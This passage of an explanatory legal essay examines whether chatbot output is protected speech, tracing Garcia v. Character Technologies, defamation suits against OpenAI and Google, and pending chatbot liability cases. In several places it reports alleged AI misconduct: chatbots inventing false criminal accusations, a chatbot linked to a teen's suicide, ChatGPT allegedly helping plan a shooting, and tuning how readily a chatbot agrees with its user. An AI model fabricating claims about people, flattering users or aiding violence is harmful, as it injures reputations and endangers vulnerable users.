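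These examples are persuasive, but they prove a little less than the critics suggest, because a law can violate the First Amendment even when the thing it regulates is not speech. Barthold gives the best example himself. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used because it singled out the press, even though ink is not speech. A court could strike down the DeSantis law similarly by looking at what the legislature was trying to suppress. Salib also leaves room for weaker First Amendment review of rules that interfere with listening. The critics can fairly reply that this is less certain protection than a holding that the output is speech.

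Defenders of the order fear that companies will use the First Amendment to escape responsibility for harm. TLPC argued that First Amendment coverage would keep courts and legislatures from dealing with dangers specific to LLMs. Garcia's co-counsel Meetali Jain, in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, welcomed the order as a way to hold companies accountable for "marketing a defective product". Mei concludes that current doctrine protects AI content, but also warns that the First Amendment is becoming "a generalized veto on governance itself".

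Some sceptics would go much further than Conway did, and further than Garcia's case requires. According to Barthold, John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn tie free speech to human beings in an early 2026 *National Affairs* essay, and would build on Barrett's opinion to cut back the speech rights of business corporations generally. Barthold objects that this would expose newspapers and broadcasters, most of which are corporations, to government control.

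CDT and EFF say that treating output as speech would not settle how strictly courts should review a regulation, and would not rule out all liability for chatbots. They take no position on whether Garcia should win. FIRE is warier of liability, arguing that companies facing it would limit their chatbots to bland answers fit for the most sensitive users, as courts feared in the cases about television and music.

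People have already sued AI companies for defamation over false statements that chatbots made about them. Volokh, who thinks the First Amendment covers AI output, has nonetheless written at length about how such suits could succeed. FIRE argues against Conway that if output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone. This argument skips a step, since a state's courts could treat a chatbot's false sentence as a "statement" in tort law without deciding what the Constitution covers. But those who doubt that output is speech still have to explain why it isn't, if it can count as a statement that ruins someone's reputation.

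Negligence law itself limits liability by requiring a plaintiff to show that the defendant owed her a legal duty of care. Courts have long been reluctant to find such a duty for authors and publishers whose words mislead a reader, though a doctor who gives a patient careless advice does owe one. Bambauer, who teaches tort law as well as free speech, has treated duty as central to AI cases since *Negligent AI Speech* (2023). Barthold makes a related concession in a footnote. People usually aren't liable for another person's suicide without a special relationship to them, but he allows that some plaintiffs might get around the First Amendment by showing that an LLM actively facilitated a suicide. He still rejects the claim that the First Amendment doesn't apply at all.

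By September 2026 the argument had moved towards this middle ground. At a Capitol Hill panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said that some of the things developers do are expressive "but a lot of them are not", and that the hard part is telling which are which. Kate Ruane of CDT thought users' speech interests were clear, but the law was still unsettled on who should be liable when a chatbot's information leads to harm: the company that built it, the one that deployed it, or the one that designed its safety rules. Barthold, who by then worked for NetChoice, said he deliberately put developers' rights third, after people's rights to receive information and to use tools for speech.

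Iorio and Barthold would probably disagree most about how to classify a chatbot's readiness to agree with its user. Barthold told the panel that a company makes an expressive decision when it sets how readily the chatbot agrees. Someone who thinks of the app as a product could call the same setting a safety feature, like the sensitivity of a brake pedal. FIRE quotes a 2025 decision in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected a similar design argument about video games. The judge compared it to saying that a ban on ending chapters with cliffhangers wouldn't affect a book's content. That comparison is a good answer to claims about a chatbot's tone or persistence, but a weak one to a claim about checking users' ages.

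### A ballot measure and an age check

Suppose a state forbids chatbots to discuss a ballot measure on raising the sales tax. Separately, a 13-year-old sues the maker of a chatbot that never asked her age. She says that she stayed up talking to it most nights and failed her school year. The main approaches treat the two cases as follows:

| Approach | The ban on discussing the measure | The suit over the missing age check |
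|---|---|---|
| Developer choice | Covered if the company chose to let its chatbot discuss politics; less clear if a court looks for a human choice behind each answer | Weak defence, because leaving out an age check conveys no message |
| Listener | Covered, because voters lose information they asked for | Covered if liability would force adults to prove their age in order to read lawful text |
| User as speaker | Covered for a user drafting a leaflet; doubtful for one who only asks what the measure does | Weak defence, because the claim doesn't penalise anything a user wrote |
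| Product design | No help to the state, because the ban is aimed at content and not at safety | The suit can proceed so far as the harm came from access to the app |

A court would almost certainly strike down the ban. The ban singles out a political subject, so a court that held that the First Amendment covers the output would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the ban is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Even a court that doubted that the output was covered could ask, as in the ink tax case, what the state was trying to suppress.

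The age-check suit is a closer case, and the listener approach causes the most trouble for it. Before Conway ruled, AEI's *Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots* noted that adults may be unwilling to attach their names to what they read. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but Barthold argues that the Court's reasoning covers only sexual material that is obscene for minors. He would have a chatbot ask for proof of age only when a user requests something that minors have no right to see. That rule would not help this girl, whose complaint is about the hours she spent, not any forbidden subject.

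Even so, a listener's right need not defeat her claim. A court could find that the right applies and still decide that a simple age check burdens adults little compared with how much it protects children. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, defends this kind of limited listener theory. But it admits that the line keeping the theory from reaching every regulation of a product that emits words is "more fragile" than supporters allow.

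The product-design approach lets the girl's case go forward without any ruling on speech, which is why Bambauer, who criticized the rest of Conway's analysis, thought that part of the order was correct. But the approach stops working if the girl claims instead that the chatbot told her that school was pointless and she believed it. Her complaint is then about the words, and the court has to decide whether they are speech.

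## What force does the ruling have now?

Conway's order does not bind judges in other cases, and no appeals court reviewed it. Character Technologies and Google asked for early review in 2025, but she refused. The parties then settled before she had to reconsider the speech question with evidence. Other judges may still follow her published opinion if they find it persuasive.

### The request for an early appeal

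In federal court a party normally has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss therefore has to go through the exchange of evidence first, and perhaps a trial. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), makes an exception if the trial judge certifies an order for an interlocutory appeal, though the appeals court can still decline to hear it. In an unrelated case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Gerber v. Twitter, Inc* (2025), set out the three conditions, all of which the party asking for the appeal must meet:

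- The order involves a controlling question of law.
- There is substantial ground for difference of opinion about that question.
- An immediate appeal may materially advance the end of the litigation.

Character Technologies had obvious reasons to seek an appeal. If the Eleventh Circuit had agreed that the First Amendment barred the suit, the company would have avoided handing over internal records and facing a jury, and the decision would have bound every federal trial judge in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) added that the first rulings on a new technology for speech have an outsized and lasting effect. The history of film partly supports this. In 1915 the Supreme Court treated films as a mere business that a state could censor, and it did not bring them under the First Amendment until 1952. But the 1915 decision bound every other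 court, and Conway's order never had that authority.

Google asked for an appeal on different grounds, and for a stay, which would have paused the case in the meantime. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) supported both requests. According to NetChoice's summary, they objected mainly to Conway's ruling that Google might be liable for aiding and abetting Character Technologies by supplying it with cloud services. They thought this contradicted *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court required culpable participation in the wrongdoing, not just providing ordinary business services. An appeal on that point could have freed Google without a decision on whether chatbot output is speech.

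Garcia opposed the appeal. Her lawyers conceded that the First Amendment questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts", according to Mealey's *Family* (2025), but said that answering them early would do little to advance a negligence and wrongful-death case. In early July, Conway rejected four outside briefs, finding them unhelpful in deciding whether to certify an appeal, Mealey's reported in *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

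A week later she refused to allow an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she did so because the case would go forward even if the Eleventh Circuit reversed her, and because the appeals judges would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations.

The first reason concerns the third condition. An appeals court could have disagreed with Conway without ending the case. She had only declined to hold that the output is speech, so the court could have decided that question alone and sent the case back for her to decide whether the speech was protected. Garcia would also still have had her claims about age checks and other features of the app. Character Technologies could object that it had invoked the First Amendment against every claim, so a complete victory on appeal would have ended the case against it.

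The second reason concerns which questions suit an early appeal. The Eleventh Circuit held in *McFarlin v. Conseco Services* (2004) that § 1292(b) is for abstract questions of law, which it can answer without studying the record, and not for how settled law applies to particular facts. Whether the speech question is abstract depends on who is right about it. A court needs to know almost nothing about how an LLM works if listeners have a right to receive words "regardless of source", as the company argued, but it needs to know a good deal if coverage depends on whether a person made an expressive choice, as Justice Barrett's opinion suggests. Conway's second reason is therefore convincing only to someone who already accepts her approach to the merits, or at least thinks the company's might be wrong.

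The company could still appeal after a final judgment, but the refusal meant it would have to litigate the rest of the case first.

### The settlement

In January 2026 the parties told the court they had reached a mediated settlement in principle. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reported on 7 January that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle several suits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. In February the Garcia settlement was still pending, and an Orlando law firm was asking the court for a share of the fees, saying it had not been kept informed about the deal. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and the judge ordered the firm to produce documents, Law360 reported. The dispute concerned only lawyers' fees and did not reopen the speech question.

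The case settled without a judgment on who was right, so the Eleventh Circuit had nothing to review. The settlement also ended the search for evidence about how engineers and users shaped the Characters. That evidence might have changed Conway's mind at summary judgment. The settlement covered other families' suits too, so judges elsewhere lost a chance to rule on the company's defence.

The order still appears in the published reports of federal trial court decisions, as 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157, and lawyers can cite it in any court. But a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, or the same judge in a later case, as the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). Another judge in Orlando could hold that chatbot output is speech without having to explain why *Garcia* was wrong or did not apply.

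Lawyers may find the order more useful for its treatment of the app as a product. McWaters and Stubblefield, two defence lawyers, cite it in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026) as an example of courts applying terms such as "product", "defect" and "design choices" to AI, after earlier disputes about social media.

### Defamation suits

Courts have come close to the speech question in suits over false statements by chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account of accusations against him. A Georgia state court granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, two days before Conway's order was filed. The court found that a reasonable reader in the circumstances would not have believed the output. It also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false. OpenAI won under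 defamation law, so it did not need a ruling that ChatGPT's output is speech.

The judge in a Delaware case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), reached the opposite result in July 2026. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 outputs of its AI tools that falsely linked him to sexual assaults, criminal convictions and the January 2021 Capitol riot. The judge denied Google's motion to dismiss.

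Google had assumed for its motion that AI output "can be defamatory", so Judge Adams took no position on that point, noting "the murky waters of defamation law in this context". Google instead argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered the necessary harm. Judge Adams rejected each argument at this stage and did not cite *Garcia*.

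Public figures, like public officials, must prove actual malice, which *Sullivan* defines as knowing or reckless falsehood. Both sides accepted for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so Judge Adams applied the rule. Nobody asked her to decide whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output, so she applied a First Amendment protection for speakers without settling that question. Her decision is consistent with the view that the output is speech, but she did not rule that it is.

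In applying the rule, she also faced a version of the problem that had troubled Conway. When the defendant is a company, a plaintiff must eventually show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Nobody at Google wrote the sentences about Starbuck, but he alleges that he sent Google's legal department two notices before the first of the 22 outputs appeared and that the company did nothing. Judge Adams thought it possible that the notices reached the right people and described the same falsehoods. Under this approach, a court can consider what people at the company knew when it decides whether the company is liable, and it does not first have to find a human author for the words to count as speech.

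The decision depends heavily on Delaware's rules for complaints, which require only a possible case, not the plausible one required in federal court. Starbuck relied partly on output in which Google's AI allegedly said that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. An LLM can invent such admissions, just as it can invent convictions. Judge Adams did not find that the admissions were true, but she would not assume they were false before the parties had gathered evidence. Once they have, Google can raise its defences again, including the First Amendment argument that it set aside.

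### Social media feeds

The closest parallel to Conway's reasoning comes from a social media case. In early August 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block California's SB 976 while Meta, YouTube and TikTok challenge it. The law stops platforms from showing children personalised feeds without a parent's consent, and it sets a default limit of one hour a day. The companies argued that their feeds are protected expression.

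Davila found that the companies had not shown "at this stage of litigation" that their feeds are expressive. He reasoned that the feeds use data about what people have watched to predict what will interest them, and that relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive judgment". Mike Masnick quotes and attacks the ruling in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). He traces it to *Moody*'s distinction between removing posts and running feeds that merely follow users' behaviour. Masnick objects that Justice Barrett raised her doubts about such feeds without proper briefing, and that judges now treat the questions she raised as settled.

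The San Jose decision closely resembles *Garcia*. Both judges required the companies to show that their software expresses something, and both found that they had not yet done so. The companies in San Jose also had to show that they were likely to win, because they wanted to stop a law before trial.

Davila did not decide whether an LLM's output is speech, and Masnick's account does not suggest that he relied on *Garcia*. Applied to chatbots, the distinction between blocking and recommending would give developers part of what they want. Forbidding a chatbot to discuss a subject resembles removing posts, while a reply composed to suit one user looks more like the personalised feed. The comparison is imperfect in both directions. A feed consists of posts by people, whose right to speak is not in doubt, while an LLM generates its own text. But a developer who trains a model to follow a detailed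 specification shapes the content more than a company whose algorithm only predicts what people will watch.

### Pending suits

The next ruling on Conway's question may come from another federal court in Florida. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in the Northern District of Florida in May 2026. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, she alleges that the accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, used ChatGPT to plan the attack and asked it when the area near the student union was busiest. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she argues that OpenAI should have built a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

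OpenAI has moved to dismiss. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. Joshi responds that free speech cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the motion has been reported.

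The judge could avoid the speech question by accepting OpenAI's argument about duty, which would end the negligence claims under ordinary tort law. If the judge does reach it, the differences from Garcia's case could help either side. ChatGPT allegedly gave factual answers to an adult, and courts have usually protected factual information more readily than sexual conversation with a child. But Joshi's husband did not use the chatbot or choose to read its output. Her complaint about the missing alert also concerns what OpenAI failed to do, which is easier to separate from what the chatbot wrote. An appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, which never reviewed Conway's order.

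Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the shooting, and in June 2026 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive practices. Because the state itself brought the suit, *Sullivan* isn't needed to show that the First Amendment applies. But the deception claim may depend on what OpenAI told the public about its product, and those statements are clearly human speech, whether or not the chatbot's output is speech.

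In AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert discusses two other suits against OpenAI. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide brought *Raine*, and the estate of a woman killed by her son brought *First County Bank*. Both suits include strict product liability claims, so the judges will have to consider whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech. They may also decide the cases on causation, because many things contribute to a suicide. Calvert thinks a finding of First Amendment protection would defeat most of the claims unless the plaintiffs could prove incitement.

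Anika Collier Navaroli wrote in Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* that courts had still not given "definitive guidance" by July 2026. She describes the companies in the Character.AI and Florida State cases as claiming speech rights for a "nonhuman speaker". This is inaccurate for Character Technologies, which relied on its users' rights.

Developers may change their chatbots before any court decides whether chatbot output is speech. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* argues that private suits could restrict what people get from AI more than legislation does, because a company facing broad liability will remove anything that might get it sued. It cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who relied on its mushroom guide and became seriously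 ill. Settlements add to this pressure, since a company that settles gives up the chance of a ruling in its favour.

### State chatbot laws

A challenge to a statute could bring the question to an appeals court faster. In October 2025 California's governor signed a law requiring chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to take steps to limit the sexually explicit material that minors see, Bloomberg Government reported. A developer could ask a judge to block such a law, as the social media companies did in San Jose. Either side can immediately appeal the decision on that request, without the permission that Conway refused.

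A court also has less room to avoid deciding whether chatbot output is speech in a case about a statute than in a negligence suit, because it cannot dispose of the case by finding that the company owed no duty of care or that its chatbot did not cause a death. The answer could still differ from one provision to another. A rule about sexual material directly concerns what the chatbot writes, and states already have some power to keep such material from minors even when it is speech. A duty to maintain a suicide protocol is partly a rule about how to run a service, but it is also a rule about output if the protocol dictates what the chatbot must write.

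Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue their developers. If it passed, developers could no longer argue that an app like Character.AI is a service and not a product, but they could still raise a First Amendment defence, because Congress cannot take away constitutional protection by calling something a product.
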